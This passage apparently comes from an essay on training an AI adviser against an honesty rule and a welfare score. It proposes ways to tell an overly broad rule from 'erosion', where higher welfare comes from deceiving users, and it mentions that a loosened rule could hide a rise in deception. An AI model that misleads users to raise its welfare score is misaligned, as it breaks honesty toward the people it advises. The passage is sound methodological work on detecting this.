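Strict limits can also protect a bad rule. Suppose the rubric requires the adviser to state the odds of living off a novel whenever someone discusses their writing. A user says she already knows the odds and wants help with a chapter. Stating them anyway annoys her and lowers her welfare score, but omitting them lowers the rule grade even though it doesn't mislead her. The welfare score is low because the rule is badly written, and keeping the rule would make the adviser worse without making it more honest.

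To tell an overly broad rule apart from erosion, the developer can collect answers that break the rule but score highly on welfare. Experts then judge whether each answer misleads the user, without seeing its welfare score or the wording of the rule. If 70 of 100 answers are not misleading, the rule is probably too broad. If only 10 are not misleading, most of the extra welfare comes from deception, and relaxing the rule would cause erosion.

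The experts' reasons should concern the purpose of the rule. "She already knew the odds" explains why the omission was honest, while "she felt better afterwards" does not. A consequentialist might also accept the second reason, but would need good evidence that W measures lasting benefit and that a general exception wouldn't damage users' trust in the adviser.

If the rule does need changing, the developer should write a narrow exception and test it on new messages before the next training run. In this case, the exception could let the adviser omit a fact that the user has shown she already knows. For at least one release, the developer should count violations under both the old and new wording, so that the revised rule can't hide a rise in deception.
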